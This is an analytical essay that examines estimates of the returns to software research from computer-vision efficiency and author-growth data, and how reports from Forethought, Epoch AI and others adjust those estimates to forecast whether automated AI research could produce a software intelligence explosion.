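| Field | Implied growth in authors over the period | Ratio estimate | Posterior median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 590-fold | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6-fold | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logical satisfiability | 6-fold | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
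| Linear programming | 4-fold | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Vision has by far the narrowest interval, probably because its author count grew so much. When input grows almost 590-fold, efficiency has time to settle and its starting rate matters less. But that growth figure is one of the most doubtful numbers in the calculation, since it depends on how a database labelled papers and how many authors it found in 2012. If research effort actually grew less, the estimate of r would change and its interval would probably widen.

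The interval also leaves out the uncertainty in the efficiency doubling time. Erdil and Besiroglu gave a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, but the Bayesian update uses only one vision figure, nine months. The random term in the law doesn't account for this doubt about how much efficiency rose, because it represents luck in research, which makes efficiency itself rise unevenly.

The omission is large. With the same author growth, a doubling time of 4 months would give a ratio of 3.3 and one of 25 months would give 0.52, a wider range than the posterior interval. A rough correction is to treat the two sources of uncertainty as independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, which gives a 90% interval for r of about 0.56 to 3.7 and roughly doubles the probability that r is below 1, to one in four. Errors in the author count would widen the interval further.

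Ho and Whitfill's later estimates have the same limitation, because they too use one average growth rate for each field and assume constant progress. Ho and Whitfill describe the evidence for this assumption as quite weak. Chan and colleagues report the 90% intervals for these estimates, and the one for vision appears to be 0.73 to 2.09. It is close to the earlier interval, as expected from the same method and much the same data, so it adds little independent support.

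### No way to test the fit

A single growth rate can't test the Jones law, because some combination of λ, β and θ will always reproduce that rate exactly. For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues could fit the law to part of the record and see how well it predicted the rest, but for vision they had only one growth rate and no other data to predict. They say that the posterior is of little value if the law is wrong, and that even the Bayesian interval doesn't capture all the uncertainty.

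We also can't use the vision data to check the form of the random term. Erdil and colleagues found that changing how randomness enters the law can substantially alter the estimates of λ, β and r. Their equation for vision has no sudden jumps, though they needed jumps to describe Stockfish. Breakthroughs such as AlexNet suggest that vision may have jumps too.

A useful test would be to apply the Bayesian method to only the first and last efficiency values in the Stockfish record and compare the result with 0.83. The median would probably be closer to 2.4, because the prior favours the ratio estimate. The interval might still include 0.83, which would be some reassurance that it is wide enough, though not that it is centred correctly.

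Erdil and colleagues nevertheless prefer the Bayesian estimate to the bare ratio because, although both depend on the Jones law, only the Bayesian estimate comes with a measure of uncertainty. This is a fair argument, but readers may mistake 0.82 to 2.42 for the full range of plausible values, when it is only the range under one set of assumptions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is suitably cautious about the results. It calls the work by Erdil and colleagues the most detailed study of returns to software research, and treats the evidence for explosive growth as plausible but inconclusive.

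### Effort follows promise

Progress attracts researchers, though more researchers may also produce more progress. Economists call this endogeneity. AlexNet's success persuaded many people to take up deep learning, so rising efficiency caused at least some of the growth in the number of authors. Suppose, as an extreme case, that research effort had no effect on efficiency, and that each doubling of efficiency drew in 61% more authors. Efficiency could still double every nine months and the number of authors every thirteen, as in the vision data, giving the same ratio of 1.45.

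Endogeneity doesn't always bias the ratio. If the Jones law holds, λ is positive and growth is steady, then λg_I equals βg_A regardless of why people joined the field. But we can't infer that λ is positive just because author counts and efficiency both rose. Fitting the law to a detailed series can also give biased estimates, and the direction of the bias depends on how researchers respond to progress. The fit overstates the effect of effort if researchers join a field when it is about to advance quickly, and understates it if they work harder when progress stalls.

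A third factor that raises both series is a more serious problem, because it can make r wrong even when growth is steady. Cheaper computation is the obvious candidate, since it probably drew people into vision research and also helped those already there. Chan and colleagues expect its growth to bias estimates of r for AI upwards.

The standard remedy is an instrument, a variable that affects progress only by changing research effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for one in the case of Stockfish and found none that was convincing and had enough data. In vision, an instrument might be a grant programme that chose among equally good research groups by lottery. Comparing winners with losers would show whether extra effort led to extra progress, though many of the winners' new ideas would spread to the losers, making the effect look smaller than it was.

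## How far r moves when the series change

The ratio estimate of r divides the doubling time of research input by the doubling time of efficiency. Researchers disagree about both growth rates, so r depends on which pair an analyst chooses. Erdil and Besiroglu put the efficiency doubling time for vision at nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months, while Hernandez and Brown put it at sixteen. On the input side, the number of authors on deep-learning vision papers grew at 0.637 a year. Davidson's figure for spending on AI software, which is actually a salary-weighted count of vision authors, grew at 0.20 a year.

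A broader measure is the number of papers at the top vision conferences, which rose by 12% a year in the decade to 2019, according to *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (2021). As a continuous rate, that is ln 1.12, or 0.113.

| Efficiency doubling time | Deep-learning vision authors (0.637) | Vision authors weighted by salary (0.20) | Papers at top vision conferences (0.113) |
|---|---|---|---|
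| 4 months | 3.3 | 10.4 | 18.3 |
| 9 months | 1.45 (published) | 4.6 | 8.2 |
| 16 months | 0.82 | 2.6 (published) | 4.6 |
| 25 months | 0.52 | 1.7 | 2.9 |

Of these twelve values, only the 1.45 from Erdil and colleagues and the 2.6 from Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* are published estimates, and the other ten are calculated. The first estimate can't be used to check the original calculation, because the growth rate of 0.637 was derived from the 1.45.

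The conference column includes vision research that didn't use deep learning, but leaves out everything the top conferences rejected. If submissions grew faster than acceptances, research effort grew faster than 0.113 and r is lower than the column shows. Teams also grew. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (2019) reports that the average paper across computer science had 2.1 authors in 1990 and 3.4 in 2012, a growth rate of 0.022 a year. Adding that to the growth in conference papers lowers r at nine months from 8.2 to 6.8. The full correction may be larger, because bigger teams explain only part of the gap between author growth and publication growth.

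The author series is by far the fastest-growing of the three. Even the number of companies publishing vision research, which rose from 20 in 2010 to over 200 in 2019, grew at only about 0.26 a year. The author series' growth rate of 0.637 could still be right, because deep learning started from almost nothing within vision, but every value of r below 1 in the table depends on it.

### The 13-month dividing line

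The number of authors grows at a rate of 0.637 a year, which means it doubles every 13 months. With this series, r is above 1 only if efficiency doubles faster than that. The two main estimates of the efficiency doubling time are nine months, which gives an r of 1.45, and sixteen months, which gives 0.82. In the standard model of automated research, progress speeds up at the first value and slows down at the second.

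Some of Hernandez and Brown's results put r very close to 1. If their 44-fold gain took six years rather than seven, efficiency doubled every 13.2 months and r is 0.99. Their figures for the compute needed to run a trained classifier, rather than train one, give 0.87 at AlexNet's accuracy and about 1.0 at ResNet-50's. But their harder training target, with a doubling time of 17 months, gives 0.77.

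Erdil and Besiroglu's central figures all give an r above 1. Their paper also summarises progress as a growth rate of 1.01 a year, which gives an r of 1.58 instead of 1.45. The halving times they calculate for accuracy targets between 60% and 84% give an r from 1.7 to 2.4. At 88%, close to the ceiling in their equation, the result is a meaningless 19.

With the other input series, r is above 1 whether efficiency doubles every nine months or every sixteen. It falls below 1 only if the doubling time is longer than 42 months for the salary-weighted series or 73 months for conference papers, so even a doubling time of 25 months leaves r well above 1. Better measurements of vision efficiency could therefore settle whether r is above 1 only if research input grew about as fast as the author series.

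If efficiency doubled every 9 months, r is above 1 as long as research effort grew by less than 152% a year. The limit falls to 68% for a doubling time of 16 months and 39% for 25 months. The number of deep-learning vision authors grew by 89% a year, and the salary-weighted count by 22%. None of these series includes experimental compute, so total input may have grown faster than the slower ones.

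### Which side matters more

Because r is the ratio of the two doubling times, a given percentage error in either one changes r by about the same percentage. A 10% longer input doubling time raises r by 10%, while a 10% longer efficiency doubling time lowers it by 9%. The doubling time with the larger percentage uncertainty therefore adds more uncertainty to r.

| Change | Factor by which r changes |
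|---|---|
| Efficiency doubling time from 9 to 16 months | 1.8 |
| Input growth from 0.637 to 0.20 | 3.2 |
| Input growth from 0.637 to 0.113 | 5.6 |
| Efficiency doubling time from 4 to 25 months | 6.25 |

On a logarithmic scale, switching between the two author-based series changes r twice as much as switching between the two main efficiency estimates. Moving across the 95% interval for the nine-month doubling time, from 4 to 25 months, changes r even more. This last comparison is a little uneven, because the input figures are central estimates with no published error ranges. With such ranges, the inputs might be just as uncertain as efficiency.

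### Matching the years

Some combinations in the table are not sensible estimates because their two growth rates cover different years. Davidson's data on computer chips show how much this can matter. From 1970 to 2008, cumulative research spending grew at 8.5% a year and the computation that a dollar buys grew at 61%, so r was about 7. From 2008 to 2018, the rates were 5.4% and 23%, so r was about 4.3. Dividing the earlier growth in computation per dollar by the later growth in research spending would wrongly give 11, and the opposite mismatch would give 2.7.

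For vision, the r of 1.45 uses a nine-month figure and an author series that both cover 2012 to 2022. Davidson's efficiency data cover 2012 to 2019, while the input data run to 2020. The extra year makes little difference. If salary-weighted input didn't grow at all that year, r would be 2.3 instead of 2.6, and if it grew twice as fast as average, r would be 3.0.

The 0.82 is less secure, because it combines efficiency growth up to 2019 with author growth up to 2022. Without yearly author counts, the growth rate for the shorter period is unknown. It is possible, however, to work out what different rates would imply, given the total growth over the decade:

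| Author growth, 2012 to 2019 (hypothetical) | Author growth needed from 2019 to 2022 | r at sixteen months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.82 |
| 0.52 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 1.19 | 1.30 |

For r to reach 1, the number of authors would have had to grow about 2.5-fold every year after 2019. That seems unlikely seven years into a boom, since new fields usually grow fastest at the start. Matching the periods would therefore probably lower r below 0.82.

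Anyone with access to OpenAlex could check this by counting the labelled authors in 2019. Conference records could provide a second check. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, collected 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024, with computer vision as a separate category. They grouped the papers into five-year periods. These periods are too coarse to isolate 2012 to 2019, but the papers could be counted by year instead.

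It is harder to shorten the efficiency period instead, because Erdil and Besiroglu's equation has a single rate of progress for the whole decade. They attribute 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 to better algorithms, but only 34% of the improvement from ResNet-50 to ViT-e, a much later and larger model. The share fell because later models used far more computation and data, so the drop does not show that algorithmic progress slowed.

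### Matching the field

The two growth rates should also describe the same research, and they don't when the input is total spending on AI and the output is accuracy on ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown cite figures showing that private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, while investment through public offerings, mergers and acquisitions rose from $5 billion to $23 billion. The total grew at 0.28 a year. They think this investment probably helped to sustain algorithmic progress. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency, which they found doubled every sixteen months, by 0.28 gives an r of 1.9.

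That number is weak evidence of the returns to vision research. Startups spend much of their money on products and sales, and an acquisition may only change who owns a company. The investment total also covers every kind of AI. The same spending growth would give an r of about 5 for translation, where efficiency rose 61-fold in three years. The investment data don't show how much of the money supported research on either task.

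A better comparison uses Davidson's input data, in which the salary-weighted number of authors in language processing grew at 0.36 a year. That gives an r of about 3.8 for translation, compared with 2.6 for vision. The translation record is short and compares only two systems, so the difference may not mean much. But it doesn't support one of Davidson's reasons for halving the vision estimate, that vision overstates the returns to AI research.

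The output series can also cause a mismatch. Hernandez and Brown describe a contest in which the cost of training a classifier to ResNet-50's accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. Dividing the rate of that fall by the growth rate of vision authors would give an r above 8. But the cost fell partly because of better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the hardware, and many of the people responsible would not appear in a count of vision authors.

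The right boundary for vision research is still debatable. Hernandez and Brown credit most of their 44-fold gain to techniques that are useful well beyond image classification, such as residual connections and batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. This is a reason to count more than the people working on ImageNet, but not to count all the money invested in AI, most of which didn't pay for this kind of research.

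### Combining the uncertainties

A simple error calculation shows how uncertain r is when both growth rates may be wrong. It treats the efficiency doubling time as log-normal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve and errors are proportional: the true value is as likely to be half the central estimate as double it. A log-normal distribution with 95% of its probability between 4 and 25 months has a median of 10 months. The standard deviation of the logarithm is

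s_A = ln(25/4)/3.92 = 0.47

Input growth has no published error range, so any figure for its uncertainty is a judgement. Suppose that it is also log-normal, with a median of 0.637 and a 90% chance that the true rate is within a factor of two, or between 0.32 and 1.27. The standard deviation is then

s_I = ln 2/1.645 = 0.42

If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation for ln r is

s_r = √(s_A² + s_I²) = 0.63

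The median of r is 13/10, or 1.31 before rounding the doubling time of authors. The 90% interval extends from the median divided by 2.8 to the median multiplied by 2.8, because e^(1.645 × 0.63) is 2.8. The table compares this result with other assumptions about input growth and with the published Bayesian estimate:

| Assumption about input growth | Median r | 90% interval for r | Probability that r is below 1 |
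|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.637 | 1.31 | 0.61 to 2.82 | 28% |
| 0.637, within a factor of 1.5 | 1.31 | 0.55 to 3.11 | 31% |
| 0.637, within a factor of 2 | 1.31 | 0.46 to 3.68 | 34% |
| 90% interval from 0.20 to 0.637 | 2.33 | 0.89 to 6.10 | 7% |
| Published Bayesian estimate | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 5% to 25% |

Uncertainty about efficiency alone makes the interval for r wider than the published one. Adding a factor-of-two uncertainty in input widens it further, making the upper limit eight times the lower one, compared with three times for the Bayesian estimate. Efficiency then accounts for 55% of the variance of ln r and input for 45%.

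The Bayesian interval takes both growth rates as given, whereas the simple calculation assumes steady growth and allows for error in the rates. Combining the two kinds of uncertainty gives a 90% interval for r of about 0.4 to 4.2, assuming they are independent and input growth is within a factor of two of 0.637.

The fourth row of the table shows that the central value for input growth matters more than its error range. In that row, the two author-based series are the ends of a 90% interval for input growth, which gives a median of 0.36. The probability that r is below 1 then falls from about a third to 7%. The resulting interval for r, 0.89 to 6.10, is similar to the 0.8 to 5 range Davidson used in simulations. If input growth were exactly 0.20, the probability that r is below 1 would be about 0.1%.

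More precise efficiency data would also change the answer considerably if the author series is roughly right. Assuming author growth is within a factor of two of 0.637, the probability that r is below 1 would be 19% if efficiency were known to double every nine months, and 69% if it were known to double every sixteen months.

The log-normal shape is only an approximation. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that the distributions of their coefficients are highly skewed and have more than one peak. Their average doubling time is 8.95 months, whereas the log-normal distribution used here averages 11 months. Centring it on nine months with the same spread would raise the median r to 1.45 and lower the probability that r is below 1 from 34% to 28%.

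Treating the errors in the two growth rates as independent is also an approximation. If the same mistake made both efficiency and input appear to grow too fast, the errors would partly cancel. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval of 0.46 to 3.68 would shrink to 0.63 to 2.72. A correlation that strong seems unlikely, because the two growth rates come from unrelated data.

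## From the vision estimate to forecasts of AI progress

The vision estimate of r comes from a period when people improved image classifiers while their computers got better every year. Forecasts of automated AI research need r for a case where AI systems do the research and the stock of computers stays fixed. Two reports from 2025 adjust the vision estimate to fit that case.

The first is *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world could prepare for advanced AI. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress that comes from better software alone. Their first evidence that r is above 1 comes from computer vision. They quote the Bayesian estimate by Erdil and colleagues, rounded to 1.4 with an interval of 0.8 to 2.4, and warn that the true uncertainty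 is wider if the number of authors is a poor measure of effort. They give less weight to chess and the other software fields, which they consider less relevant to advanced AI. Their best guess is that r lies between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 after allowing for fixed hardware. The second range is centred on 1, so it leaves open whether progress would accelerate.

Progress could be fast for a while even if r is below 1. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year.

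### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Thomas Houlden wrote the second report, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They call the vision estimate the best-quality data on the question and make five adjustments to it:

| Adjustment | Reason | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Training efficiency and authors in computer vision | | 1.4 |
| Capability | Cheaper training also produces more capable AI researchers | × 2 | 2.8 |
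| Post-training | Models also improve after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experimental compute | Computation for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Hardware scale | Researchers can no longer look for easy improvements at ever larger scales | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Diminishing returns | Software gets closer to its limits before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The last step amounts to a 30% cut, so every step in the chain is a multiplication. Together, the two upward steps multiply r by 2.9 and the three downward steps multiply it by 0.3. The result is close to the starting point only because these large adjustments nearly cancel.

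### The case for the upward steps

A laboratory can use cheaper training to save money or to get a better model. To compare these uses, Davidson and Houlden define a doubling of software as any improvement that helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. They ask how many such doublings one doubling of training efficiency is worth. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden trust the experiments more and settle on 2.

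The argument for counting capability is strong. A million copies of a system that can't design a useful experiment may be worth less than a few copies of one that can. Eth and Davidson point out that AI's growing economic importance has come mostly from new abilities rather than from doing old tasks more cheaply, and that developers usually prefer a more capable model to a cheaper one.

The size of the adjustment is much less certain. Ho and Whitfill note that very little evidence exists on whether a researcher who is twice as smart is worth two researchers. They think returns to intelligence could be very high, which would raise r. But if research output is measured by intelligence instead of saved computation, it has probably grown much more slowly than efficiency has, which would lower r.

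Post-training covers everything done to a model after its main training run, such as fine-tuning it on examples, improving the prompts and giving it tools. The ImageNet figures leave out gains from post-training, which have been large for language models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review from February 2026, lists estimates that individual techniques improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30, and that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought a gain of about tenfold on some tests. A factor of 1.45 looks modest compared with these estimates.

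But r compares output with input, and this step adds output without adding the people who produced it. The vision author count doesn't include the many researchers who now work on post-training. If their number grew as fast as post-training improved, the returns to their work would be about 1, and including them would lower the average from 2.8 instead of raising it. Davidson and Houlden also concede that post-training may have strongly diminishing returns if the underlying model stays the same.

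The result depends heavily on both steps. r would be 0.83 without the post-training step, 0.60 without the capability step, and 0.41 without either.

### Training a model and running it

The vision estimate measures the compute needed to train a model, not the compute needed to run AI researchers. Eth and Davidson therefore caution that it doesn't translate directly into a condition for an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI also treats gains in running efficiency separately from the training estimates.

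Davidson and Houlden address this in an appendix, where they ignore capability and consider only how many more copies the same computers could run. Research on the best balance between model size and training data implies that after a fourfold gain in training efficiency, models need only a half to a quarter of the compute to run. Using this range lowers r from 1.4 to about 1. They then raise it to between 1 and 2, because developers can also reduce the compute needed to run models in other ways, such as training a small model to imitate a large one or storing numbers with fewer digits. They conclude that r is still fairly likely to exceed 1.

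The starting point is plausible, since Hernandez and Brown's figures for running classifiers give an r of 0.87 to 1.0. But the appendix leaves out the three downward adjustments from the main calculation. Applying them would reduce the range from 1–2 to 0.3–0.6. Even without the hardware-scale adjustment, the range would be 0.5 to 1.05. The case for acceleration therefore depends on AI researchers becoming more capable as well as more numerous.

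### Fixed computers

The cut from 4 to 3 reflects that vision researchers had more computation for experiments every year, while automated researchers in this scenario would not. Davidson and Houlden keep the cut small because they think the most important experiments are about as large as the best models. Since those models grew too, the extra computation didn't let researchers run more of these experiments, so an increase in their number can't explain past progress.

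This cut fits poorly with the rest of their model, which gives labour and experimental compute equal weights in a Cobb-Douglas formula. With equal weights, the share of past progress due to labour is

g_L/(g_L + g_K)

where g_L and g_K are the growth rates of labour and experimental compute. For this share to be 0.75, compute must have grown only a third as fast as labour. Vision authors grew at 0.64 a year, so compute would have grown at 0.21, more slowly than the 0.28 that a constant budget would have bought as chips improved. If compute per author had merely stayed the same, the share would be one half and r would end at 0.8.

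Davidson and Houlden could reply that only the number of near-frontier experiments matters, and that this number hardly grew. But then labour may be of little use without more of those experiments, and the Cobb-Douglas formula would be wrong. The data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* are too ambiguous to settle this.

### The 9/16 step

The next reduction in r accounts for the size of experiments, not their number. Each time laboratories got bigger computers, researchers could look for methods that work only at the new scale, where nobody had yet found the easy improvements. This source of progress disappears when hardware is fixed. To estimate its size, Davidson and Houlden compare the nine-month doubling time for vision with Hernandez and Brown's sixteen-month one. Hernandez and Brown measured progress at a fixed accuracy, so Davidson and Houlden treat their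 slower rate as progress without growing hardware and multiply r by 9/16.

This attributes the whole gap between the studies to hardware scale, although the studies also differ in method, sample and period. The gap may not be real, because the interval around the nine-month figure easily includes sixteen months.

Hernandez and Brown's comparison also holds accuracy fixed rather than hardware, so its training runs shrank over time. Laboratories with a fixed stock of computers would keep using all of it, and could still benefit from methods that work best in large runs. For both reasons, the cut may be too large. If hardware scale explained half of the gap in log terms, the factor would be 0.75 and the final r would be 1.6.

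Newer evidence from language models suggests that the concern is sound. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments by Gundlach and colleagues as showing that efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year in small training runs and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Measured in logarithms, the first growth rate is 0.44 times the second. Using 0.44 instead of 9/16 would reduce r further, to 0.94. This comparison is imperfect too, since automated researchers would have large computers, just not growing ones. The gap between two vision studies is a poor way to measure the effect, but ignoring it would probably make r too high.

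### Approaching the limits of software

The final step assumes that returns worsen steadily as software approaches its physical limit. Davidson and Houlden place that limit about ten tenfold improvements away and assume that r falls by the same amount with each one, reaching zero at the limit. Starting from 1.7, r falls by 0.17 with each tenfold improvement. They expect about three such improvements by 2030, which would lower r by about 0.5.

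The distance to the limit is largely guesswork, as the paper acknowledges. It estimates that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, and assumes that training the first AI able to automate research will take 10²⁸. Matching the efficiency of human learning would then take about four tenfold improvements. The paper adds four to ten more tenfold improvements for advantages that AI could have over the brain, such as better teaching material and direct communication between copies.

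This calculation is slightly inconsistent with the rest of the report, where the limit lies 6 to 16 tenfold improvements beyond full automation, with a midpoint of 11. Adding the three improvements expected before full automation makes the total 14, and r would fall to about 1.3 instead of 1.2. The assumption of equal steps matters more. Returns could collapse far from the limit if further gains require huge experiments, or they could stay high until software has nearly reached the limit.

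### How firm is 1.2?

Changing one step at a time, and leaving the others as Davidson and Houlden set them, gives the following results:

| Change to the chain | Final r |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
| Capability factor of 1.7, from machine-learning experiments alone | 1.0 |
| Capability factor of 2.5, from human productivity alone | 1.5 |
| No post-training step | 0.83 |
| Compute per author constant in the past | 0.80 |
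| Hardware scale explains half the gap between the vision studies | 1.6 |
| No hardware-scale step | 2.1 |
| Neither upward step | 0.41 |

Davidson and Houlden account for uncertainty in r by drawing it from a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6 in their simulations, a factor of three on either side of the median of 1.2. This gives a 58% probability that r exceeds 1.

The range is wide but probably too narrow. Uncertainty about vision efficiency, author growth and the fit of the Jones law gives a 90% interval of about 0.4 to 4.2 for the unadjusted starting figure. If each of the five adjustments could also be wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the errors were independent, the 90% interval around 1.2 would run from about 0.27 to 5.3. The probability that r exceeds 1 would hardly change, because the median is close to 1. But extreme values would become more likely, including the high values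 that produce the most dramatic forecasts.

Other forecasts use values close to 1.2. The economic model GATE sets returns to software research near 1.25, the figure in Davidson's 2023 takeoff report. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Davidson got 1.25 by halving another vision estimate. Both calculations rely on computer vision and on the same forecaster's judgement.

### What the forecast does with r

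In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, r determines whether progress speeds up after full automation, but a separate parameter determines how much faster progress is at the start. They put this initial speed-up between 2 and 32, with a median of 8, relying mainly on surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model. A further parameter, p, measures how much faster progress goes when more AI researchers work at the same time. Each doubling of software changes the length of the next one by a factor of

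2^(p(1/r − 1))

With the median values of 1.2 for r and 0.3 for p, each doubling initially takes about 3% less time than the one before. But r falls as software improves, and drops below 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit. By then, the pace of progress has risen by at most about a third. Most of the speed-up in the median case therefore comes from the initial eightfold jump, which doesn't depend on the computer vision estimate.

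Other values of r make a bigger difference. If r is 0.6, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so progress slows to a quarter of its initial pace after ten doublings. If r is 2.4, each doubling initially takes 11% less time than the last, and the acceleration lasts much longer because r has further to fall before it reaches 1.

Across all the simulations, there is roughly a 60% chance that software improvements alone produce at least three years of AI progress within one year, and a 20% chance that they produce at least ten. Here a year of progress means a year at the recent pace, including gains from bigger computers. In a variant that simulates the gradual approach to full automation, r starts from a median of 1.7 because the final downward step is no longer needed. The chance of at least ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, although this variant also assumes that software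 starts further from its limits. Davidson and Houlden call the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its specific numbers.

### Evidence from language models

Language models are much closer than vision models to the systems that might automate research, so an estimate based on them would need fewer adjustments. Ho and Whitfill counted papers that OpenAlex labels as both "natural language processing" and "deep learning", and compared their growth with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. The central estimate of r was higher than for vision, and its 90% interval lay above 1. Taken alone, this result suggests that the vision estimate understates the returns to AI research.

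Allowing for fixed experimental compute reverses the conclusion. Ho and Whitfill give compute two thirds of the weight in research, which divides every estimate by three. All their central estimates then fall below 1, including the one for language models. Davidson and Houlden's equivalent adjustment cut their estimate by only a quarter, so the two teams disagree more about the role of compute than about the returns.

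Faster efficiency growth would instead raise r. In a review, Epoch AI guesses that training efficiency now improves about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. It suggests that using this figure instead of the threefold one would raise r several-fold. But if the estimate of research input stays the same, r would only roughly double, because r depends on growth rates and ln 10 is 2.1 times ln 3.

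Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and that the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year. If research input grew between twofold and 3.3-fold a year, r is between 0.9 and 1.6 with threefold annual efficiency growth, and between 1.9 and 3.3 with tenfold growth. These figures measure the return to doubling researchers and computers together, so they too must be reduced if the computers stay fixed.

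Epoch AI also argues that these estimates credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. Better training data could be an exception, since it might keep improving without bigger computers. Anson Ho, who wrote the review, concludes that a software explosion is less likely than he had thought, though still possible.

### Returns to research as one factor of three

Cunningham and colleagues avoid folding everything into a single adjusted r. In their model, acceleration requires

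r × ε_RC × ε_CA > 1

The first factor is the ordinary return to research, estimated from two growth rates. The second, ε_RC, is the percentage by which effective research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%. The third, ε_CA, is the percentage by which capability rises when training efficiency rises by 1%. Together they describe a loop in which better efficiency makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort improves efficiency.

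The usual threshold of r = 1 applies when the other two factors multiply to 1, so that doubling efficiency doubles research effort. The threshold is higher if doubling efficiency less than doubles effort, as it would while people still do much of the research, and lower if it more than doubles effort. A vision estimate of 1.45 therefore isn't enough by itself to tell whether AI progress is about to accelerate.

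To put numbers on the condition, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They define capability as e raised to this score, so one more point on the index is one unit of log capability. Across models, the score rises by about 6.5 points when the natural logarithm of training compute rises by 1, or by 4.5 points for each doubling. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, which makes ε_CA 6.5. With an r of 1 for language models, the loop is strong enough if

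ε_RC > 1/6.5 = 0.15

In other words, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. Studies at that time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff later reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. The product of the three factors is then about 0.56, well below 1.

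Several things suggest that 9% is too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and a survey of technical workers by the evaluation group METR found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% a point. Faster work by staff also raises total research effort by a smaller percentage, because experiments need computers too. If labour has a third of the weight, 9% becomes 3%. The calculation also combines a productivity gain from one model with the score of another.

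However, 9% is an average since early 2025, and the gain per point has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues expect this and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute used by coding assistants is consistent with a rising gain, though it measures the company's use of AI rather than its benefit from it.

The threshold also depends on r, which brings back the uncertainty in the vision data:

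| Return to research | r | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| Vision, sixteen-month doubling time | 0.82 | 19% |
| Language models, threefold efficiency growth | 1.0 | 15% |
| Vision, nine-month doubling time | 1.45 | 11% |
| Language models, tenfold efficiency growth | 2.1 | 7% |

A gain of 9% is too small in the first three rows but large enough in the last. It becomes large enough when r reaches about 1.8, which is inside the published interval for vision. For a gain of 3% to be enough, r would have to be above 5.

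The same model provides a check on Davidson and Houlden's decision to double r for capability. Cunningham and colleagues also describe AI's contribution to research as the number of AI researchers times C^γ, where C is capability. Older estimates of how developers can trade training compute for running compute imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. One doubling of training efficiency is then worth 6.5γ, or between 1 and 2, doublings of the number of AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden's value of 2 is at the top of this range. With a value of 1, their final r would be 0.6.

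In this version, the loop strengthens as a larger share of research spending goes on running AI researchers, because the second factor equals γ times that share. If r is 1 and γ is 0.3, the share would have to exceed 51% for progress to accelerate. If γ is instead 0.15, no share would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues think the share is still low.

Even if the product is above 1, it might not stay there. If AI is good at improving only one part of the training process, the other parts eventually account for nearly all the cost, and further gains in the first part hardly matter. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a time and then slows.
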